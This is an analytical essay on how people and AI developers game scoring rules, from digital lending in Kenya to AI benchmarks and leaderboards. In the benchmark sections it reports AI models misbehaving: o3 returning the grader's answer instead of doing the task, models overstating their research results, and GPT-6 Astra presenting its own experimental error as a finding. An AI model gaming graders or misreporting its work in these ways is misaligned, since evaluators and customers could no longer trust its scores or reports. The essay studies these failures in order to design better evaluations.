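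How much a lender loses by dropping a proxy depends on how much people would game it. Suppose a borrower's reliability is the sum of income and caution, which vary independently and by the same amount. The lender can verify income but cannot measure caution. It has a proxy that equals caution plus random noise that varies as much as caution does. Income alone explains 50 percent of the variation in reliability, and adding the proxy at its best weight raises this to 75 percent.

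Now suppose borrowers start to game the proxy by different amounts, unrelated to their income or caution. The lender subtracts the average increase and keeps the old weights.

| Increase in the proxy's variance due to gaming | Variation in reliability explained by the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 150% | 37.5% |

The lender does better with the proxy until gaming has doubled the proxy's variance, and better with the causal-only rule after that. Gaming might easily double the variance of the number of text messages sent, but it might never come close to doing so for variation in call length. A lender could lower the weight on the proxy instead of dropping it, but it would need to know how hard the proxy is to game to choose the right weight.

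Proxies can also be good incentives, as when Ana can lower her reported card balance only by paying off debt. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a causal feature affects the target, which affects a proxy. Say that mathematics courses (the causal feature) improve a student's research ability (the target), which improves the papers she writes before applying for a PhD (the proxy). She can also polish the papers without learning anything. Suppose a unit of effort on courses improves the papers twice as much as a unit of polishing, and the squares of her two efforts can add up to no more than a fixed total. If the university rewards only the papers, she puts twice as much effort into courses as into polishing. Her research ability then rises 89 percent as much as it would if the university rewarded the courses directly. If a unit of effort on courses improves the papers only half as much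 as a unit of polishing, the figure falls to 45 percent.

A rule that rewards a proxy can also lower the target. In a similar example by Miller and colleagues, this happens if working on the proxy makes the causal feature harder to maintain. A student may drop a course to find time to polish her papers.

Researchers had also hoped that models built on causal features would predict well in new places or populations, as they should if a cause works the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Models restricted to causal features did not predict better in new settings than models that used every available feature. The question is still being studied, for instance in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*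 (2026), which considers cases where data are limited.

Nastl and Hardt's result weakens the general case for causal features, but the changes they studied were not strategic. When a lender takes its model to another region, cautious people there probably still use their phones in much the same way, so the proxy keeps working. But if the lender rewards people for using their phones like cautious borrowers, it weakens the link between phone use and caution that made the proxy useful. The study shows what an evaluator may lose by dropping proxies when nobody is gaming them. To find out what it gains when people do game them, someone would have to publish one rule with proxies and one without, attach rewards to both, and compare their predictions after people had responded.

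### Tests where the task is the target

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a proxy for what most customers want from an AI model. A developer can raise it by drilling the model on the format, without making the model any better at writing reports or fixing software. The closest equivalent of a causal feature is a test made up of the work the customer wants done. A company that needs a model to fix bugs in its accounting software can test it on real bugs from that software. A developer who trains the model to do well on such a test is also training it to do the job.

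The comparison with lending is inexact because income helps to cause repayment, while fixing ten bugs is a sample of the ability to fix bugs. The sample has to be new each time to avoid contamination, and it can also be too narrow. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks built to resemble paid digital work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that a model could do a whole job, which often includes working out what the task is.

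True and reported values can also differ in AI tests, where the true value is the work a model does and the reported value is its grade. OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to write a fast program but instead returned the scoring system's own answer. Although the task was close to something a customer might want, the test failed because the grader accepted a false report. Hard-to-fake grading helps protect an AI test from false reports, as tax records do for a mortgage application.

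An evaluator should be particularly careful with results that a model reports about itself. Epoch AI built a test in which models try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent research paper they have never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the paper's improvement. Owen and Bye (2026) answer the question in their title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A grader who relied on the model's summary instead of measuring the improvement might have missed the shortfall.

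Causal experiments should be much easier with AI models than with borrowers. A researcher can copy a model, train one copy on a particular kind of task and compare both copies on real work a few days later. This would show whether training for a benchmark also improves what customers care about. But outsiders can run this experiment only on models whose weights they can download. For other models, they depend on the developer.

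### A 17-point gap on real work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own work. Epoch AI began this effort with *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), which called the use of complex benchmarks to predict job automation "fundamentally flawed". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders check each result against a rubric that lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

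In the October round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer versions in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so someone who relied on the index to choose a model for this kind of work would have had no reason to prefer Fable.

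OpenAI may have trained its model for the benchmarks, but the gap has several other possible explanations. Hong and colleagues list training for the test among the reasons why benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. They also list designers' habit of choosing tasks that are easy to grade. Designers also tend to set the difficulty so that a benchmark distinguishes new models from old ones, which makes it a poor measure of how a model compares with a person.

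A combined index can also hide different strengths. Lee broke down the previous versions' scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 166 on the whole index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. Astra's overall lead came partly from a record 170 in mathematics. If the newer versions differ in a similar way, part of the gap may reflect how little of Epoch's work resembles a mathematics benchmark. A customer who needed proofs might find that Astra did better on their real work.

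Chance may also have played a part. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then probably be real, but its true size could be anywhere from a few points to about 30.

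The 17 points therefore show that the index and the work tasks measure different things. To show gaming, an evaluator would need evidence about the benchmarks themselves. If Astra's scores fell much further than Fable's on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, training for the test would become the more likely explanation.

Epoch's measure also depends heavily on its graders. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader checking only whether the report contained a clear finding might have given it credit. Someone had to understand the experiment to see that the finding was an error.

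Experts who can do this are expensive, so an evaluator might use an AI model as the grader instead. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer could train a model to match such a grader's preferences and raise its score, even on fully realistic tasks, without improving its work. Even with human graders, a developer who knew the rubric could train a model to meet every requirement in it and neglect whatever it left out.

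One of Epoch's results is harder to fake. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Like a lender that keeps its loans, they bear the consequences of a bad result, since a bad chart would waste their time or end up in their own publications.

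## Scoring rules that allow for the cost of manipulation

A lender that keeps a proxy in its score usually gives it the weight that best predicts repayment in past data. This ignores how borrowers will respond once the rule is in use. A *strategy-robust rule* instead has weights fitted to the behaviour that the rule itself will produce. To find those weights, the evaluator has to know roughly how much money or effort people need to manipulate each feature and how much that differs between them, and most evaluators try something simpler first.

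### Secrecy and retraining

Many companies keep their scoring rules secret and re-estimate them from time to time, but outsiders can still work out a secret rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's loan approvals in Africa for several months. The fraudster worked out what the algorithm rewarded, took $30,000 in a single day and vanished. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

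Retraining means fitting the rule again on recent data. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight object that an evaluator who relies on retraining learns about manipulation only by making mistaken decisions. The rule may also never stop changing as it is retrained, even if nothing else changes.

A one-feature example shows why. Suppose a lender wants to know each borrower's natural level of some feature, and natural levels have a variance of 1. Each borrower moves the feature by the lender's weight, b, times her gaming ability (the inverse of her manipulation cost). Gaming ability has a variance of 9 and is unrelated to natural levels. The lender can always subtract the average increase, so only the differences between people cause trouble. The weight that best fits the resulting data is then

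1 / (1 + 9b²)

In the old data nobody had a reason to manipulate, so b was effectively zero and the best weight was 1. Once the lender uses that weight, gaming ability accounts for nine-tenths of the variation in the feature, and retraining cuts the weight to 0.1. At 0.1 hardly anyone manipulates, so the new data look almost clean and the next retraining raises the weight to 0.92. The weights end up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13 forever. In this example, retraining would settle on a single weight only if the variance of gaming ability were below 4.

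Björkegren and colleagues simulated the same problem with 10,000 people and three features. The first feature is the best predictor and the easiest to manipulate, and a random half of the people can manipulate features at a tenth of the cost to the others. The final figures are in an online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a weighted sum, has an average squared error (or loss) of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,198 in use. The error in use is so large because, by the response formula, a weight of about 3 on the first feature lets half the people gain 9 points and the other half about 90, while the true values have a standard deviation of only about 3.

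Retraining shifts nearly all the weight to the other two features, and the loss falls to 1,491. People then stop manipulating the first feature, so it looks like the best predictor again. The third rule is almost identical to the first, with a loss of about 4,215. Björkegren and colleagues find that the loss is still swinging after a thousand rounds, by then between about 8,400 and 1,100. An evaluator who checked each rule only against the data used to fit it would see a loss below 2 every time.

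The swings die down if the evaluator retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round. In Björkegren and colleagues' appendix, the third rule fitted this way has a loss of about 10, and the loss eventually settles at 7.19, which is a good result. But giving everyone the average score would also produce a loss of about 10, so the first three rules are no better than that, and a lender might need years to get past them.

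Computer scientists call this kind of problem *performative prediction*, prediction that changes the data it is applied to. Perdomo and others introduced the term in a 2020 paper. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the paper works out when repeated retraining can cope with such changes, including changes unrelated to gaming. Even when retraining settles, it only finds a rule that fits the behaviour that rule produces. A different rule might produce behaviour that gives the evaluator more information.

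### Predicting the response before choosing the weights

For a strategy-robust rule, the evaluator puts people's response into the calculation from the start. Someone with natural level n and manipulation cost c will show the lender n + b/c. If the score is a constant a plus b times the feature, her score will be

a + b·n + b²/c

Ordinary least squares chooses a and b to minimise the average of (y − a − b·n)², where y is the target. The strategy-robust rule minimises the average of

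(y − a − b·n − b²/c)²

The additional term is each person's predicted gain from manipulation, which depends on the weights. A computer can search for the best weights in the usual way once it has estimates of the natural levels and the costs of manipulation.

In the one-feature example, the target is the natural level and the constant removes the average gain. The average squared error is then

(1 − b)² × variance of natural levels + b⁴ × variance of gaming ability

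The first part is what the lender loses by giving real differences too little weight. The second part is the error that gaming adds, and doubling the weight b multiplies it by 16. With variances of 1 and 9, the total is smallest when b is one-third.

| Weight | How the lender chose it | Error on the data used to fit it | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitted on old data | 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | Retrained once | 0.9 | 0.81 |
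| 0.92 | Retrained twice | 0.08 | 6.4 |
| 0.33 | Predicted the response first | 0.44 | 0.56 |

A lender that ignored the feature would have an error of 1, so two of these rules are worse than nothing.

Average gaming ability doesn't appear in the error formula. If everyone had the same manipulation cost, the second part of the formula would be zero and the best weight would still be 1, however much people manipulated. The method therefore cuts the weight on features whose manipulation varies most between people, which could in principle differ from the features people manipulate most. In the Kenyan data, when a behaviour was easier to change on average, its ease of change also varied more between people, nearly in proportion.

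The best scoring rule changes if people's ability to game it helps predict the target. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the people the evaluator wanted to reward found manipulation easier. The strategy-robust rule kept almost the same weights as ordinary least squares but lowered everyone's score by a constant, which cut the loss from 20.5 to 10.4. When the people the evaluator wanted to reward found manipulation harder, the rule cut the weight on the easily manipulated feature from 1.96 to 0.31, and the loss fell from 80 to 29.

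In the three-feature simulation, the strategy-robust rule gives the first feature a weight of 0.29, compared with 3.01 under ordinary least squares. Its loss on the training data is higher than that of least squares, at 7.27, but its loss in use is 6.86 rather than 4,198. A loss of 6.86 is still more than two-thirds of the loss from ignoring the features altogether, so allowing for manipulation doesn't recover most of the information that the features contained before anyone gamed them.

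LASSO, a popular method for reducing a model's weights, takes no account of manipulation costs. It adds a penalty for every unit of weight to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample, and the features that add least to prediction in the training data drop out first. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues with two features, the better predictor costs an eighth as much to manipulate as the other. As the penalty rises, LASSO drops the feature that is hard to manipulate and keeps the one that people will game, while the strategy-robust rule shifts weight toward the feature that is hard to manipulate.

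### Why the evaluator has to commit

Suppose the lender in the one-feature example adopts the weight of one-third and collects new data. A regression on those data will give a weight of one-half. Switching to that weight would reduce the error from 0.56 to 0.50 if borrowers kept behaving as they do now, but they would respond to the change, and the error would rise to 0.81. To keep the error at 0.56, the lender has to stick with one-third, even though its analysts will have evidence every year that a higher weight would reduce the error.

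In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik compare the best rule under commitment with a *fixed point*, a rule that retraining would leave unchanged. The best committed rule is flatter, meaning it gives manipulable data less weight than the fixed point does. In the example above, the fixed point is a weight of about 0.40, with an error of 0.60, so commitment improves on it only a little. The bigger gain comes from avoiding the cycle, since retraining from the old data never reaches the fixed point.

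Some evaluators can commit to a scoring rule more easily than others. Frankel and Kartik list Google's search results, Amazon's product rankings and government programmes as cases where a single designer sets the rule. In a competitive market, such as lending based on credit scores, each lender does what is best given how borrowers already behave. A lender that deliberately gave a feature too little weight would offer worse terms than its rivals to the borrowers who look best on that feature, and would probably lose them. Frankel and Kartik suggest that making the market's decisions more accurate would require government policy or collusion between lenders.

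Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends the muddling model to several features. According to Björkegren and colleagues, it characterises the equilibrium and considers how much depends on the evaluator's ability to commit. An evaluator might commit by letting someone else calculate the score. If a credit bureau underweights card balances and gives lenders only the combined score, a lender that later wants to give balances more weight can't, because it doesn't see them separately. This fails if the lender can also buy the full credit report.

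### The phone experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi with the Busara Center, a local research organisation. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including when they called and texted, which apps they opened and how they charged the battery. The app produced more than 1,000 features from this data, much like the apps that Kenyan digital lenders use. Each week it offered participants a new challenge with a cash reward. The study ran for 27 weeks and ended in January 2020.

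The first stage measured manipulation costs. In some weeks participants earned the same amount whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid a randomly chosen rate for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent after 6 p.m. A few participants lost money for each action instead. Because the rates were random, if people paid more for texts sent more of them, that is good evidence of how they respond to payment.

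The table gives some of the final cost estimates from Björkegren and colleagues' appendix. The last column uses the response formula, in which a behaviour changes by the reward divided by the cost.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra actions a week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
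| Making a call | 0.480 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |

Making calls was about 14 times as costly to manipulate as sending texts, but the estimates are noisy. In a simpler analysis by Björkegren and colleagues, an extra cent per text was associated with 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16. They also found that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change her behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9 percent, so most of the variation came from differences the researchers could not observe.

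In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. Other challenges rewarded people for looking intelligent, married, technically skilled or sociable. The researchers already knew the true answers from a survey, a reasoning test and earlier phone records. They randomly assigned each participant a standard rule, fitted with LASSO, or a strategy-robust rule, and either hid the rule or showed it. People who saw the rule got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that displayed what they would earn. Every rule used at most three features to fit on a small screen.

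The standard rule for income added 0.625 shillings for each call made, subtracted 0.395 for each text sent and added 0.065 for each text received. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.542 shillings, but subtracted only 0.107 for each text sent. It ignored texts received and instead subtracted 0.121 for evening texts, which are harder to manipulate. By the response formula, a typical person would send 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule and 3 fewer under the strategy-robust rule, leaving aside the deduction for evening texts.

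People responded to the scoring rule when they could see it. Across all the challenges, 75 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction when people could see the rule, compared with 38.5 percent when they could not. In the income challenge, people who could not see the rule sent more texts and made fewer calls, the opposite of what it rewarded, though neither change was statistically significant.

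The researchers measured how far each payment was from the correct payment for the person's true characteristics. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) across all the challenges.

| | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing participants the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent. Switching from the hidden standard rule to a visible strategy-robust one increased error by 9.3 percent, which Björkegren and colleagues treat as the accuracy lost to transparency once the evaluator has adapted to it. The strategy-robust rule's own error was 11 percent higher when it was visible than when it was hidden. When participants could see the rules, the strategy-robust ones were 11 percent more accurate than the standard ones, a statistically significant difference (p =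 0.021). When the rules were hidden, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

Keeping the rule secret was still the most accurate option, since even the hidden standard rule did better than the visible strategy-robust one. But participants had only a week for each challenge, and the researchers made sure that nobody who had seen the rule for a characteristic later faced a hidden version of it. A real lender's customers have years to experiment and can tell each other what works. The experiment shows how much accuracy a lender would lose by publishing its rule, but not how long the rule would otherwise stay secret.

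### How well the model predicted behaviour

For income alone, the appendix compares the errors the model predicted with those the researchers observed. The predictions use the final cost estimates and slightly updated rules.

| Income challenge | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error, rule hidden | $3.572 | $3.584 |
| Predicted error, rule shown | $3.876 | $3.591 |
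| Observed error, rule shown | $3.675 | $3.484 |

The strategy-robust rule is predicted to cost about a cent in accuracy when nobody can see it and to save 28 cents when everyone can. The observed saving was 19 cents, but each rule had fewer than 100 participants and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.495). The evidence that the method works therefore comes from pooling the challenges.

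These errors are close together because phone use predicts income poorly in this sample. It explained less than 3 percent of the variation, so paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error of roughly $3.62. If the prediction is right, the standard income rule does worse than that once it is published, while the strategy-robust rule still does very slightly better. A lender with more informative data would have more accuracy to lose to manipulation.

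Across all the challenges, the model overestimated the error of the standard rules when they were visible, predicting about $7.80 when the researchers observed $4.64. Its prediction for the strategy-robust rules was close, at $4.02 compared with an actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works more by avoiding weights that encourage a lot of manipulation than by predicting manipulation exactly.

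They also tested whether differences in gaming ability matter as much as the theory implies. When they removed the unexplained differences between people from the model, it ranked the visible rules about as poorly as a model that assumed no manipulation. It ranked them well with a moderate amount of variation and badly with too much. An evaluator who estimated only the average cost of manipulating each feature would have missed most of the method's benefit.

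### Limits of the Kenyan evidence

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so participants competed for small rewards. The average payout was about $5, similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but a reward doesn't have to be repaid. Real borrowers could be more cautious, because someone who manipulates her score to get a loan she can't afford may suffer for it later. But the prospect of larger loans could make them try harder to manipulate their scores.

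The researchers chose which characteristics to test partly because the two methods gave noticeably different rules for them. They acknowledge that this favours characteristics for which manipulation matters, so the average gain across all possible predictions would probably be smaller. Some of the rules tested in the field used preliminary cost estimates or contained a minor coding error. The median such rule was expected to deliver 90 percent of the final version's improvement, so these faults may have made the method look slightly worse than it is.

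An evaluator could get some of the benefit more simply by dropping the features that are easiest to game. Björkegren and colleagues criticise choosing features by theory as a "dogmatic prior", but they tested a version that chose features by their measured costs. For income, a LASSO rule restricted to the half of the features that were costlier to manipulate had a predicted error of $3.602 when the rule was visible, about a cent worse than the strategy-robust rule. For intelligence, the same restriction made the prediction slightly worse than the standard rule's, because it removed useful features. Dropping features still requires knowing which ones are easy to manipulate, so the cost experiment may be more useful than the formula the researchers applied to its results.

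The field test covered only weighted sums and assumed that manipulation costs rise with the square of the distance. People's responses increased roughly in line with the reward, as that assumption implies, though they seemed to react less to penalties. Björkegren and colleagues had earlier extended the approach to decision trees. Many lenders now use far more complicated rules, and people may respond to their beliefs about such a rule instead of to the rule itself.

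Because the model leaves out productive responses, the method may reduce the weight on the feature that encourages borrowers to improve. It also doesn't count the effort people waste on manipulation that changes nobody's rank.

### What it would take for an AI benchmark

The Kenyan study did not involve AI models, so applying its method to them is an inference. The manipulation cost of a benchmark would be what a developer has to spend to raise a model's score by a point without a matching gain in general ability. A researcher could estimate it by giving several models with downloadable weights task-specific training for each of several benchmarks, spending the same amount on each benchmark, and recording how far each score rose. The researcher would also have to test the models on unrelated tasks to avoid counting real improvement as gaming.

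Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work on training on the test task provides some of the data such a scoring rule would need. Their extra training raised scores much more on GSM8K than on MMLU, but it also used about six times as many practice questions for GSM8K. Dividing each gain by the money spent to achieve it would be a first step.

The designer of an index that combines benchmarks could then use the estimates to set its weights. Suppose two benchmarks measure ability equally well, with independent errors that each have a variance of 1. Developers can game only the first, and their ability to game it has a variance of 16. If they respond to the weights as the formula predicts, an index that weights the two equally has an error variance of 1.5. Dropping the first benchmark reduces this to 1, but giving it a weight of 25 percent reduces it to 0.69, because the benchmark still adds useful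 information when its weight is low.

Developers may not respond to the index in this way, because its designer controls only part of their incentive. If customers and journalists quote the first benchmark on its own, a developer will keep training for it whatever its weight in the index. A lender has a similar problem when landlords and insurers use the same credit score, but the lender can at least decide what a borrower gains from its own loans.

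The cost estimates would also be harder to get than in Nairobi, where researchers could pay more than 1,500 people at random. Only a handful of companies build the leading AI models, and they have little reason to reveal what it costs them to raise a score. Researchers would therefore have to guess how these costs differ between developers, which matters most for the weights. The Nairobi researchers also knew each participant's income from a survey, but nobody has an equally direct measure of a model's general ability.

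The model may also be wrong to assume that each additional point costs more than the last. A developer that has already built a large set of practice questions can reuse it on its next model at little extra cost, and an AI agent that finds the answer file can get full marks at once. Costs would also change with every generation of models. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that evaluators could sometimes work out manipulation costs from market prices, such as the price of a phone call, and update them as prices change. For a benchmark, the equivalent would be the prices of computing power and practice questions.

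Rough estimates of manipulation costs might be good enough for some purposes. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for using their phones differently. The guesses implied that calls were only 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as texts, while the experiment found they were about 14 times as costly. Even so, in the appendix's simulations, a rule for predicting income based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did, with a predicted error of $3.644 when people could see the rule. For predicting intelligence, the guesses brought no improvement. An index designer could cheaply survey engineers about which benchmarks they would find easiest to train for, then test the answers on a few open models before changing any of the index's weights.

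## Evaluation protocols that remove the reward for gaming

A benchmark's designer can't control how much a high rank is worth to developers. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) take that value as given and ask whether the designer can change the test so that preparing for it is no longer worthwhile. They study *tune-before-test*, a protocol in which the evaluator gives every model the same task-specific training before scoring it.

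### A race with no resting point

In Chen and colleagues' model, the designer announces the protocol, and each developer then decides how much benchmark-specific training to do. An AI model's score depends on its ability and this training, but the developer's reward depends only on the AI model's rank. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

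Suppose model A would score 70 without special training and model B would score 67. Each extra point costs either developer 1 unit, first place is worth 10 units more than second, scores are whole numbers, and A wins ties. If neither developer pays for special training, B's developer can spend 4 units to reach 71 and take first place. A's developer can then retake it by spending 1 unit to tie. The two keep raising their spending until both models score 76. B's developer would now have to spend 10 units in total to win a prize worth 10, so it gives up and spends nothing. A's developer no longer needs to spend its 6 units, so it stops too, and B can again overtake for 4. At every point, at least one developer wants to change its spending.

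If first place were worth only 3 units more than second, B's developer wouldn't spend 4 to get it. Neither developer would do extra training, and A would stay ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, no developer does extra training and the models rank by ability. An equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as the extra reward for the higher rank.

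The proof assumes that a stronger model needs less training to reach any given score, and that this advantage doesn't shrink at higher scores. If a weaker model's developer could gain by training enough to rank above a stronger model, the stronger model's developer could gain by training enough to retake its place. So any stable ranking has the models in the right order. The developer in last place then gains nothing from its training and stops. The next developer up can now keep its rank without training, so it stops as well, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top.

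Chen and colleagues conclude that leaderboards fail mainly by encouraging an endless race, and less by settling on a wrong ranking. But their proof covers only developers who each choose a fixed amount of training. Developers could also randomize that amount, as players do with their moves in rock-paper-scissors, and then an equilibrium can exist in which the wrong model often ranks first. In the example, if developers can choose fractions of a unit, B ranks first about 45 percent of the time in that equilibrium.

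The incentive to overtake another model is strongest where moving up one rank brings a large reward, such as when only the first-place model gets attention. It is also strong where scores are close together, as on old benchmarks where every leading model scores near the maximum and new ones where every model scores very low.

### Giving every model the same training

Tune-before-test relies on diminishing returns. The first practice questions teach a model the format and raise its score quickly, while later ones add less and less. Under the usual protocol, a developer can gain those early points for its own model with a little practice. If the evaluator gives every model that practice before testing, each further point takes the developer more work.

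Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a curve on which performance, measured in log-odds, rises with the logarithm of 1 plus the amount of training. Suppose two models learn at the same rate and have the same lowest and highest possible scores, and the weaker one needs 13.7 units of training to match the stronger one when nobody else trains. The extra training it needs is then

13.7 × (1 + shared training)

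After 100 units of shared training, the weaker model needs another 1,384 units to catch up. If the stronger model also learns faster, the requirement grows even more quickly.

To check their assumptions, Chen and colleagues trained five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on Winogrande, a benchmark in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to. The models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers used size as a stand-in for ability. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, and fitted a curve to its scores.

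| Shared training | Fewest extra steps that change the ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| 3,000 steps | 384,668 |

The second figure is about 128 times beyond the range of the data, so it is safer to read it as "a great many". The models also differed in size far more than close competitors are likely to differ in ability. On HellaSwag, one of eight other benchmarks in the study, a smaller model could not catch up with a larger one through further training, so there was no race to prevent. The assumptions held on most of the nine benchmarks, with a few anomalies.

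An evaluator may not need anything like 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the shared training that makes overtaking unprofitable:

shared training ≈ (value of the higher rank / catch-up effort)^γ

The value of the higher rank is how much training a developer would be willing to do to get it. The catch-up effort is how much training the weaker model needs to catch up when there is no shared training, and γ is the weaker model's learning rate divided by the stronger one's. For the pair of Qwen models hardest to keep in order, the catch-up effort was about 13.7 units and γ was about 0.33. If the higher rank is worth 1,000 units, the ratio of its value to the catch-up effort is 73, and 73 to the power of 0.33 is about 4. So roughly 4 units of shared training would deter a developer willing to do 1,000.

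The result depends heavily on γ. A value of 0.33 means that the stronger model learns three times as fast, and the evaluator then needs 4 units. If both models learned at the same rate, it would need about 73, which is still modest. The size of the reward matters less when γ is low. At 0.33, a reward 100 times larger would raise the requirement only to about 19 units. The figure of 13.7 is a rough estimate. It is lower than the 18 steps in the table, apparently because the shortcut used to calculate it ignores differences in the models' lowest and highest possible scores.

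### Do the new rankings agree?

If rankings reflect ability, different benchmarks should rank models similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, which uses the same protocol under the name "train-before-test". They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without first giving every model the same training for each benchmark. The training raised the average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put about 76 percent of pairs of models in the same order without the training and 88 percent with it, so the training halved the disagreements.

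This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the conflict between benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the new rankings are right. The rankings could also agree because the training made every benchmark measure the same thing, such as how easily a model learns from examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol may blur the difference between what a model can already do and how well it adapts. Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use, and their own protocol for judging what it could achieve after adaptation.

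### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that each model has a single level of ability. Chen and colleagues show that it also holds for several abilities if each benchmark has its own fixed mix of them. The protocol then ranks models by that mix, so a correct ranking on a mathematics benchmark would still be little evidence of how well the models write.

The proof also assumes that scores contain no noise. Chen and colleagues point out that the scores can represent averages, but a leaderboard ranks models by the scores they actually get. If two models would average 90 and 89 percent on tests of 1,000 questions and their errors are independent, the weaker one will score higher about 23 percent of the time. Noise also changes the incentive, because a little extra training improves a developer's chance of winning even if it can't guarantee a win. Shared training still helps, since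 it makes each additional training step less useful.

Developers in the model know each other's abilities exactly. Real companies keep unreleased models secret, and a company that doesn't know whether its rival is one point ahead or ten may train as a precaution. Chen and colleagues list both noise and uncertainty about competitors as questions for later work.

A more practical obstacle is that the evaluator has to train the models. It can do this for models with downloadable weights, but for a closed model it needs the developer to share the weights or offer a training service. If the developer did the training itself, the evaluator would have to trust it to use only the agreed data. The evaluator also has to pay for training every model on every benchmark and needs suitable practice data, which many newer benchmarks don't include. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts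 in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a reinforcement learning version of the method that needs no separate training set, though it still needs access to the model. This version brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, about as close together as the original method did.

Tune-before-test also doesn't correct for leaked answers. The proof assumes that, with enough training, each model's score levels off at a limit set by its ability. A model that has memorised the test questions can score above that limit, and training it on other questions won't bring its score back down.

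### Entering the same model twice

Because rankings are noisy, developers can also climb by entering more models, as some did privately on Chatbot Arena. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra entries help even if all of them are public. Each copy of a model gets its own random set of votes, and so another chance to be lucky. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one company enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36 percent.

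Hays and colleagues simulated this, treating Arena's published ratings from January 2026 as the models' true quality. In the specialised rankings for coding, expert prompts and long conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, one extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average. Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained most, and those at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing.

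The You-Rank-We-Rank remedy requires each company to rank its own models. The site calculates ratings from the votes as usual, but then caps each model's rating at the lowest rating of any model the company ranked above it.

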